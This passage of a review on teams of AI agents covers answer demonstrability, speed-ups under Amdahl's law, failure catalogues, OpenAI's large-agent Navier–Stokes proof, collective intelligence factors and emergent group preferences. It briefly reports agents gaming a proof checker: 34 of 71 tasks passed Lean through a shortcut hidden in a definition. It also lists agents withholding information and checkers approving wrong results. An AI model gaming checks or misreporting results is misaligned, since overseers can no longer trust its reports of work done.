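### Recognising the right answer

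A second team in the September study, of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, learned its strategies from 25 graduate-level science questions. It averaged 72.8% on three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, while its best member averaged 65.9%. The team's average was only 0.7 points above that of a single model given an equal budget, and well below the any-member baseline of 79.6%.

At least one of the team's candidate answers was right on 87.9% of the questions, but the team lost 15 points by choosing wrong ones. The questions lacked what psychologists call demonstrability, the extent to which a group can recognise a correct answer once someone has produced it. An anagram has high demonstrability because anyone can check the letters. A claim about an obscure chemical reaction has much less if nobody present can look it up.

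Pappu and colleagues measured demonstrability by showing a panel of ten other models a correct and an incorrect solution from the team, without labels, and asking which was better supported. Guessing would be right half the time. Across eight benchmarks, they then compared the panel's accuracy with the team's improvement over its best member.

| Benchmark | Panel picks the correct solution | Team's gain over best member (points) |
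|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69% | 29.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 56% | 20.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 55% | 20.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 54% | 10.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53% | 7.3 |
| HMMT 2026 | 52% | 13.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52% | 2.7 |
| Physics | 42% | 6.1 |

The two columns put the benchmarks in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90, *p* = 0.005), and the result holds when any one benchmark is removed. But a rank correlation doesn't show how close the scores are, and six of the panel's eight lie between 52% and 56%, barely better than guessing. On physics, the panel preferred the wrong solution more often than the right one. The judges were weak models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and they may also have made the same mistakes as each other. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

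Another possible explanation is that a team gains more when its best member's score leaves more room for improvement. The team gained least on the three benchmarks where its best member already scored above 70%. Ranking the benchmarks by the best member's score gives a correlation of −0.76 with the team's gain, almost as strong as the correlation between demonstrability and gain. Eight benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations.

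The idea is still plausible, because a group can't benefit from a correct answer that it doesn't recognise. It would also help explain why agent teams have achieved so much in mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of an argument. But Lean only checks that a formal statement has been proved, so someone must still check that it is the intended statement. In one research swarm described by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 34 of 71 tasks passed Lean's check through a shortcut hidden in a definition.

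### Speed and reach

A team can also be useful without solving anything new, by finishing sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, studied this with Amdahl's law, a formula that engineers use to predict how much faster a job will run on several computers. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *s* agents and the rest has to be done in order, then

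speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90% of a job can be divided, five agents finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.18) = 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. If only half can be divided, five agents finish it 1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.7 times as fast, and the limit is two. These speed-ups are upper limits, because the formula leaves out the time agents spend coordinating.

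Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents coding jobs with 20 parts each, such as building a library of mathematical functions. In some jobs nearly all the parts were independent, while in others most had to be done in sequence. Each team used copies of a single model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, speed-ups followed the pattern the law predicts, with a median of 1.36 across all jobs. When the agents divided the work among themselves, the median was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work or started a part before the code it depended on existed. Teams that divided the work themselves had a median of 19 failed tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. The self-organised teams coped better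 with slow members, because a faster agent could take over an unfinished part.

On the mostly sequential jobs, teams with assigned work also used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

The researchers compared how long teams and single agents took to do the same jobs, so these results are about speed. A team extends what is *possible* only if it finishes a job that a single agent couldn't. If the single agent would fail however long it worked, the team's success would show that collaboration creates a new ability. If the agent would fail only because it ran out of time or memory, a faster agent or one with a larger memory might do just as well as the team. Comparing a team with one agent over the same number of hours can't distinguish these cases.

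### How teams go wrong

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built what *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) calls the reference catalogue of failures in agent teams. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of runs, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups:

- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores the requirements of its task or repeats steps.
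- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent withholds information, ignores a teammate's input, fails to ask for clarification or drifts away from the task.
- **Verification:** the team stops too early, or a checker approves a wrong result.

Only the second group is specific to teams. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or approve its own mistakes, so a long list of failures doesn't show that one agent would have done better. The third group includes the problem behind the knowledge team's 15-point loss, since a team that can't recognise a correct answer will approve wrong ones.

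*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because even capable people can fail in a badly structured organisation. The catalogue can't establish this by itself, because it describes what went wrong with the models and frameworks of its time. The prediction has to be tested on later models.

A failure in the catalogue also may not be what caused a run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents and found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

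The harmful compromises in the ranking tasks may not be typical of other work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs and found that sycophancy and poor sharing of information were extremely rare. In the ranking tasks, by contrast, the researchers deliberately gave one agent knowledge that the others lacked.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

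The most impressive achievement of any agent team so far came from the much larger system that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations. The problem was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that it can. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Problems and some easier ones. The agents used an unreleased model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite.

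Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it reached a solution 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the work on Navier–Stokes had used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

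The proof covers a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. This settles two of the four official versions of the problem, though most people have the versions without a force in mind. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the forced version as easier and less interesting. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown without a force. That month, mathematicians at Fudan University published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which reworks OpenAI's construction.

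The proof is enough, without a control group, to show that OpenAI's system can solve the problem. An evaluator deciding whether such a system is dangerous may not need to know which part of it was responsible for the result.

But the system included people as well as agents. OpenAI's staff chose the versions of the problem, moved agents to the most promising one and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and passed them to other groups, including the one that found the proof. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the work also relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which had already produced singularities with forces that were not smooth.

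It is much harder to say what the organisation of the agents contributed, because OpenAI has reported no comparison with a simpler system. Running a single agent with 130 billion tokens would show whether the work needed a team. Running ten thousand agents that could not send messages would show whether communication helped, or whether the system succeeded because so many agents tried. A third run, without the Euler solution and the pooled ideas, would show how much the result depended on the staff's guidance.

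The published figures are only limited evidence. If all the Navier–Stokes messages came from the successful group, each agent sent about 270, or three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message. The agents therefore did most of their work between messages. The messages could still have been important, since one good idea could have redirected hundreds of agents.

The figures also don't show how long one agent would have needed. The estimate of a century is right only if the work divided perfectly. If just 1% of it had to be done in sequence, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from 10,000 agents to 99-fold, and one agent working at the same speed could have finished in about a year. A single agent would have to keep track of the problem for that long, and nobody has tested whether one can.

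Smaller groups have produced related results. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, worked with Claude and Codex for about a year and by mid-August had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, although OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before its release. Also in August, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an unreleased version of Claude used about 60 subagents and 31 million tokens to make a large advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly four thousand times as many tokens. The problems are too different to compare directly, but a major result evidently doesn't always need thousands of agents.

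Gusev and Bernal Neira also doubt that elaborate organisation helps. They spent months building tools to direct AI research, and found that this structure mostly got in the way. They then gave groups of agents a topic, some papers and an instruction to keep going, with a fresh agent to review each result, and got results within a day. They did not compare the two approaches using the same models, so this is an observation from experience. Still, it suggests that strategies which helped a team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 could be unnecessary or even harmful for today's models.

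Cost is one reason nobody has run the missing comparisons. A mathematician at OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Starting with the Euler problem would be far cheaper. Nearly 100 agents solved it in 50 hours, which is about 5,000 hours of agent time, or seven months for one agent. OpenAI could give the same problem to 100 agents that can't communicate, using the same model and number of tokens. If they solved it about as often as communicating groups did, the messages contributed little. If they repeatedly failed where communicating groups succeeded, that would be much better evidence that a team can do what its members can't than the Navier–Stokes proof is.

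## Does a group of AI agents have a general ability that a test can find?

The Navier–Stokes proof shows what one group of agents did with one problem, but an evaluator usually wants to know how a team will do on work it hasn't tried yet. If groups have a general ability, a few tests could take the place of many, as a short intelligence test does for a person. Otherwise, evaluators have to test every team on every kind of task. Eight models can form 792 teams of five if a team may include several copies of a model, and more if teams can also differ in which members talk to each other.

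### A definition that covers groups

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence for any system that receives information and acts in pursuit of goals. An agent π acts in an environment μ, which sends it observations and rewards. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale that never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

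where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. One with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue therefore scores very low, because it can do only one fairly complicated thing. A crude program that remembers which actions have earned rewards scores higher, because it can learn a little almost anywhere.

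Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial exists that fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters any K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight a thousandfold.

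The definition suits groups because it places no limits on what happens inside the agent. A team that takes in one stream of information and produces one stream of actions counts as an agent. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that a fully universal test that finishes in a reasonable time is only a theoretical idea, though narrower versions are possible. It predicts that people will need such tests for collectives as well as for individual machines.

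### Groups on a grid

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe published a practical version in 2010, and *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (Chmait, Dowe and colleagues, 2016) extended it to groups. A group's score is the average reward per member per step, averaged over a set of test environments. Because all environments count equally, the score avoids the dispute over simplicity, but it depends on which environments the tester picks.

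The agents moved around a grid with two special objects, Good and Evil, which each repeated a pattern of moves. An agent earned one point for sharing a cell with Good and half a point for being next to it, and lost the same amounts for sharing a cell with Evil or being next to it. It could see only its own cell and the adjacent ones. The table gives average scores over 1,000 tests of 50 steps for simple agents that always move to the best cell they can see. The grid sizes are inferred from the uncertainty that Chmait and colleagues report.

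| Method | Grid of about 10 × 10 | Grid of about 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ten agents leaving signals for their neighbours | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Ten agents following whichever has found the best reward | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ten agents pooling everything they see | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Ten agents copying an expert when they see it | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Communication helped most when the agents had a large area to search. Pooling their observations raised their score by 14% on the small grid and multiplied it by five on the large one. Copying the expert, which knew where Good would go next, raised the score by about 70% on both grids. Copying was the best method on the small grid, but pooling scored nearly three times as high on the large one. When the agents started next to Good and didn't have to search, these groups did no better than the same agents alone.

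Difficulty had a different effect on groups of agents that learned by trial and error and shared what they learned. Their advantage over lone learners was greatest at a medium level of difficulty. One group scored twice as much as a lone learner on a grid of about 15 by 15, but only one and a half times as much on the largest grid. The groups also coped better than lone learners when Good's movements became harder to predict.

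Larger groups generally scored higher, but each new member added less than the one before, and extra members hardly helped groups that relied on the expert. Scores also depended on how a group was organised. When one member dictated every move, the agents did about as well as they would have alone. Chmait's *Understanding and Measuring Collective Intelligence Across Different Cognitive Systems* summarises related experiments in which communication could greatly improve groups whose members perceived little.

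Averaging over members can give a team with a division of labour a low score even when one member does well. Chmait and colleagues tested a hierarchy in which each agent received reports from those below it. The agent at the top scored well, but about half the members were at the bottom and received no reports, so the group's average was low. If the group had needed only one good answer, the hierarchy would have scored much higher. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013), a thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, gives more weight to specialisation and simulates how a group divides different problems among its members.

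The simulations also don't establish a general ability. An average score isn't evidence of one, because researchers can average any scores, even unrelated ones. The best way of organising the group also changed with the size of the grid. Chmait and colleagues explicitly did not assume that their test measured general intelligence. Researchers have to compare many groups on many tasks to find out whether groups that do well on one task also do well on others.

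### A common factor in 108 groups

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, using the method by which Woolley and colleagues had found the c factor in human groups. They built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each agent answered a question, read the answers of the members it was linked to and revised its own, over two or three rounds in total. The system then combined the answers. In some groups all the members were linked to each other, in others a central agent was linked to everyone else, and in the rest the links were random.

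The five tasks were answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects, solving mathematics problems, finding legal chess moves, programming, and writing sentences that included given concepts. The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, about twice the 0.28 in the first human study. The first factor explained 66.3% of the variance and the second 18.7%. As in the human study, the large percentage mostly follows from the average correlation, since with five tasks that all correlated at 0.55, the first factor would explain 64% of the variance.

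The correlations between pairs of tests varied widely around the average. Scores on the multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming correlated with each other at about 0.85, so these three tests measured nearly the same thing. Chess and writing scores correlated at only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

This pattern also limits how well the factor predicts scores on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues calculated the factor from four tasks at a time and compared it with scores on the fifth. The correlation was above 0.8 for the three closely related tasks but only around 0.5 for chess and writing. The factor therefore accounts for more than 64% of the variance on a task that resembles the others, but only about a quarter on one that doesn't.

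Even so, the factor had some practical use. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict a group's factor score from its design alone. They added this prediction to two existing methods for choosing which agents communicate with which. On tasks not used in the design, the resulting teams scored 4.6% higher on average, or about three percentage points.

The sample is smaller than it looks because each arrangement of models appears twice, once with two rounds and once with three, and the two versions usually have very similar scores. There are 54 distinct arrangements, all made from the same eight models. The duplication also makes the program's accuracy on unfamiliar groups (an R² above 0.8) less impressive, because a random split would often put one version of a group in the training half and the other in the test half.

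### Whether the factor is just the models' own ability

Bates and Gupta argued that the human c factor was really the members' own intelligence. The objection is stronger for AI groups, because a group can have a general factor without having any ability of its own. Suppose a group only averaged its members' scores, and researchers picked the members independently at random. Averaging would shrink the variance on each task and the covariance between tasks by the same proportion, so the correlations between tasks would be the same for groups as for single models.

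Single models have a strong general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, almost the same as the figure for groups. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for recent leading models. These studies used different models and tasks from Zhou's, so the close match with Ilić and Gignac is partly coincidence. But they show that we should expect a general factor to account for about 66% of the variance even in groups that add nothing to their members' abilities.

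Zhou and colleagues argue that collaboration matters more than the members' ability. In their analysis, skill congruence, which is the correlation between each agent's ability and its number of links, had more than half the total importance in predicting a group's factor score. The members' average ability had 37%.

That makes it a doubtful measure of collaboration, because it depends on the members' ability as well as on the links between them. In a group with a central agent, it largely reflects whether a strong model is at the centre, where every other member reads its answers. Zhou and colleagues also predicted groups' scores from their members' scores on the same five tasks, whereas the human studies gave members a separate intelligence test.

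A list of a team's members is not enough to predict its performance, because their arrangement also matters. Five of the two-round groups contained the same five models, with a different one at the centre each time. Their factor scores ranged from 86.7 to 108.4 on an IQ-like scale, where 15 points is one standard deviation. But groups with a central agent generally did better when the central model was better, so the difference may come mainly from which model's answers prevail.

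A better test would first predict each group's score on each task from its members' scores and how they are connected. If groups that beat the prediction on mathematics also tended to beat it on writing, something other than their members' ability would be helping them on both. Zhou and colleagues don't report this comparison. For now, the simplest reading is that the factor mostly reflects how good the models are and which of them has the most influence.

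The tasks may also have favoured this result, because a single model could attempt all five. None required negotiation or joint action, which parts of Woolley's battery for people do, or gave members different facts to combine, which Li and colleagues did on MoltBook. A group unusually good at coordinating would have had little chance to show it. The models are also old and the groups had fewer than ten members, so the results may not apply to large teams of current agents.

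Even if a general factor came entirely from the models, it could let an evaluator rank teams for similar work with a few tests, though testing the models might do that just as well. It would explain little about why some teams do better. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy between models and human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive, and the same caution applies to comparing groups with human test-takers.

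### Information that only the whole group carries

Scores alone can't show whether a team does well because its members adapt to each other or because the individual agents are good. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for the difference in the agents' behaviour. His method splits into parts the mutual information between agents, a measure in bits that Tran and Kiela applied to agents' messages.

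The standard example is the exclusive-or rule, under which the result is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two fair coins set the inputs, and the result depends only on whether the inputs match. Someone who sees only one input has an even chance of guessing the result, while someone who sees both knows it for certain. The inputs together carry one bit of information about the result, and this information is called synergistic because neither input carries any of it alone. If both inputs were copies of the result, the information would be redundant, because either would be enough. If the first were a copy and the second an unrelated coin, the information would be unique to the first.

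For two agents X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the four parts add up to the total:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + redundant + synergistic

Researchers can measure the total information and the information each agent carries alone, but these measurements give only three equations for four unknowns. To solve them, researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that no definition is best for every purpose.

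The choice of how to define redundancy can create apparent synergy where there is no cooperation. Suppose two agents ignore each other and each repeats its own last move, which is equally likely to be high or low. Each agent's present move gives one bit of information about the pair's next moves, and the two present moves together give two bits. A common definition sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which is one bit here. That leaves no information unique to either agent and one bit of apparent synergy. Riedl's main definition gives the same result. Riedl therefore compares the real records with shuffled versions to remove patterns that don't depend on coordination.

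### The guessing game

Riedl tested the method on a game in which ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all reason in the same way get stuck. If the target is 127 and all ten agents choose 12, the total is 120, too low. If they all then move to 13, the total is 130, too high. The group can succeed only if members choose different numbers, for example if seven choose 13 and three choose 12.

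Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each agent also received a persona with an invented name, occupation and personality. In the theory-of-mind condition, the agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

One measure asks whether the group's total error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added together:

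score = I(group error now; next group error) − Σ I(each agent's guess now; next group error)

A positive score suggests synergy, and the typical score was above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a significant result at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups, so an evaluator could learn little about a single team from this measure.

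Using a second measure, Riedl found synergy between pairs of agents in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of theory-of-mind groups. But when he measured how well three agents together predicted the group's next error, trios had clear predictive power in the theory-of-mind groups and almost none in the other two conditions. Even in the theory-of-mind groups, the best pair in each trio usually predicted the error about as well as all three. Agents in these groups also developed the most distinct habits, such as consistently guessing lower than others. Riedl concludes that the instruction to think about the others turned a loose collection of agents into a coordinated group.

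The results for pairs depend heavily on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple time trends, the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy but the theory-of-mind groups didn't. When he compared the groups with simulated agents that searched without coordinating, only the theory-of-mind groups passed. He considers the second comparison stricter, which is reasonable, but a result that can reverse with the choice of analysis needs replication.

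### Synergy without better performance

The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with both did better (*p* = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that members need to share a goal and contribute different things. He estimated that the theory-of-mind instruction raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the 95% interval just includes zero.

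Groups of Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen3 agents succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 groups, and did better with personas or the theory-of-mind instruction than without them. Thinking about the other agents could also backfire, as when some Qwen3 agents reasoned endlessly about what to guess. Groups of the much smaller Llama 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

Synergy does not necessarily improve performance, because it measures how agents jointly determine an outcome, and that outcome can be a failure. Suppose two programming agents work on separate files that use the same function, and each decides independently whether to rename it. The program works if both rename it or neither does, and breaks if only one does, which is the exclusive-or rule again. If each agent renames the function half the time, knowing one agent's choice doesn't help us predict whether the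 program will work, but knowing both lets us predict it with certainty. The pair therefore has the maximum possible synergy, even though its program breaks half the time.

A team can also do very well with no synergy. If ten agents all know the right answer, their information is redundant, and the team will still be right if nine of them fail. Riedl and Rosas point out that redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy can disappear when the team loses one member. An evaluator might reasonably prefer the redundant team for a job where errors have serious consequences.

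Synergy also doesn't show that a team is better than a single agent. In Riedl's game, one agent controlling the whole total could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is hard only because ten agents share control of the total, and larger groups found it harder. Riedl says he isn't trying to show that teams outperform single agents.

Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This definition is more precise than most talk of a whole being greater than its parts, but it doesn't identify new abilities. For example, if an AI reminds someone of a fact they knew but couldn't recall, Riedl and Rosas count the result as synergy because the fact appeared only when the two interacted.

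The number of parts in the full decomposition also grows so fast with team size that researchers can't calculate the decomposition for six or more agents, so Riedl examined his groups of ten in pairs and trios. He also used only one game, so we can't tell from his results whether a group that coordinates well in it would do so on other tasks. Researchers could test this by giving the same groups several tasks that require coordination and checking whether the groups that work well together on one also do so on the rest.

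## Do tests of single agents predict how a group will behave?

Evaluators would not have to test every team on every kind of task if they could predict a group's behavior from tests of its members. An old puzzle about voting shows how such predictions can fail even when every member is perfectly consistent.

Suppose three purchasing agents have to choose one of three suppliers, X, Y and Z, by majority vote.

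| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

Agents A and C prefer supplier X to Y, A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever supplier the group chooses, two of the three agents would prefer a different one.

If the agents vote on two suppliers at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes. If they start with X and Y, X wins but then loses to Z. Starting with Y and Z makes X the final winner, and starting with X and Z makes Y the final winner, so whoever sets the order can choose the supplier. An outsider could also drain the group's money by charging a small fee for each change of supplier. The group would vote to pay the fee to switch from X to Z, then from Z to Y, and then from Y back to X.

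Condorcet noticed such cycles in the eighteenth century. If three members rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%. Members with identical rankings can't produce one, so copies of one model should be less likely to do so unless their roles or instructions give them different priorities.

Each of the three agents would pass a test of consistency, but the group would fail it. The group's behavior is still predictable, because anyone who knew the three rankings and the voting rule could work out the cycle before the first vote. An evaluator would therefore have enough information after recording each agent's full ranking, but not after checking only whether each agent was consistent.

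### Preferences that appear only in a group

A group of AI agents can depart from its members' preferences even when all of them are copies of one model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions form. Two agents, drawn at random from a population, each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees what the other picked, and remembers its last five meetings. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a population, and they get no reward for wider agreement.

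The researchers used four models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and eleven pairs of words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his". They defined an agent's individual preference as its choice before it had interacted with any others. The collective preference was the share of 1,000 runs in which the whole population settled on each word.

In populations of 24 agents, the collective preference differed from the individual one in three ways. Interaction could amplify a preference, as when populations of agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" even more often than individual agents chose it. It could create a preference, as when populations of agents with no leaning between "White" and "African" mostly settled on "African". It could also reverse a preference, as when populations of agents that individually preferred "straight" settled on "gay".

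An ordinary bias test, in which a model chooses once, would miss the last two effects as well as differences between models. When choosing between "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual preference, but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

The size of the population mattered too. These are the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African".

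| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

For almost every model and pair of words, there was a population size beyond which every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more, so a test of three Llama agents together would have wrongly predicted the choice of a group of 24. Populations of the same model can reach opposite outcomes only because one is bigger, according to NERDS (2026), the research group of one of the co-authors.

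Population size matters because chance has more influence in small groups. In a small population, a few early matches on one word can fill most agents' memories with it, and the others follow. In a large population, these chance effects cancel out, and even a slight bias towards one word in how agents respond to their memories eventually decides the outcome.

"Misalignment" in the paper's title means a gap between individual and collective preferences. It doesn't mean the population did anything harmful, and the researchers take no position on which word it should have chosen.

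### Predicting large groups from individual responses

A simplified version of the game shows how a reversal can happen, and how an evaluator could have predicted it. Suppose each agent remembers only the last word it heard. With no memory, it says "red" 60% of the time. After hearing "red" it says "red" 80% of the time, and after hearing "blue" it says "blue" 95% of the time. If a share *a* of a very large population says "red" in one round, the share in the next round is

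0.80*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*) = 0.05 + 0.75*a*

The share falls from 60% to 50%, then to 42.5%, and eventually levels off at 20%. The population ends up mostly saying "blue", although each agent preferred "red" at the start. A test of one agent with an empty memory would give only the 60%. Two more measurements of the same agent, the 80% and the 95%, are enough to predict the reversal.

Flint and colleagues did this with real models. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in any of 1,365 memory states, and for each state they obtained the model's probability of choosing each word. Let x_k be the share of agents in state *k*, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. In a very large population, the shares change according to

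dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j), summed over all states *i* and *j*

The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, and the sum counts agents entering it. Physicists call this a mean-field method because it treats each agent as interacting with the average of the whole population instead of with particular partners. The population stops changing when the two terms balance, which usually happens only when everyone uses the same word.

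For some pairs of words, only one of these two outcomes is stable, so a large population always ends there. For others, both are stable, and which one the population reaches depends on the starting mix. The method also explained why large simulated Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" stayed mixed, since neither outcome was stable.

Measurements of one agent at a time, together with the rule for who meets whom, were enough to predict what a large population would do. This partly answers the claim that group behaviour can't be predicted from a group's members. The reversals looked surprising only because the individual test had covered just one of 1,365 memory states. The equation is less useful for small populations, where chance matters, but Flint and colleagues could still use the same measurements to simulate them and estimate the odds of each outcome.

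The method relied on a very simple game. Each extra meeting that agents remember roughly quadruples the number of possible memory states, to about 1.4 million with ten meetings. Agents that exchange ordinary text have no comparable list of states. All the agents used the same model, and any of them could meet any other. When the researchers let agents add short written reasons for their choices, interaction still created preferences that grew stronger in larger populations. But that version was too expensive to run at as many population sizes, and it is not yet known whether reversals occur in it.

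What each agent can see also affects whether the method works. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced the agents in eight published simulations with simple formulas, each fitted to between a few hundred and a few thousand answers from a real model. If every agent reacts to the same population-wide number, such as the inflation rate, the prediction error shrinks with the square root of the population, so it is a tenth as large with a hundred times as many agents. If agents react to their neighbours or to news that only their own community sees, a formula for the average agent leaves out that local information, and the error stops shrinking as the population grows and can increase.

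For example, suppose agents sell their shares if they think prices have fallen by more than 10%. If they all see a fall of 6%, nobody sells. If half of them see no change and the other half see a fall of 12%, the average is still 6%, but half of them sell. A model that tracks each community separately can correct such errors, but an evaluator then has to know how the population is connected.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

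Another study of large groups appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026. In its preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw a list of all the others' choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no instruction to agree.

Let *m* be the majority's lead, which is the number of agents with the first option minus the number with the second, divided by the total. The chance that an agent picks the first option was close to

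P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(β*m*))

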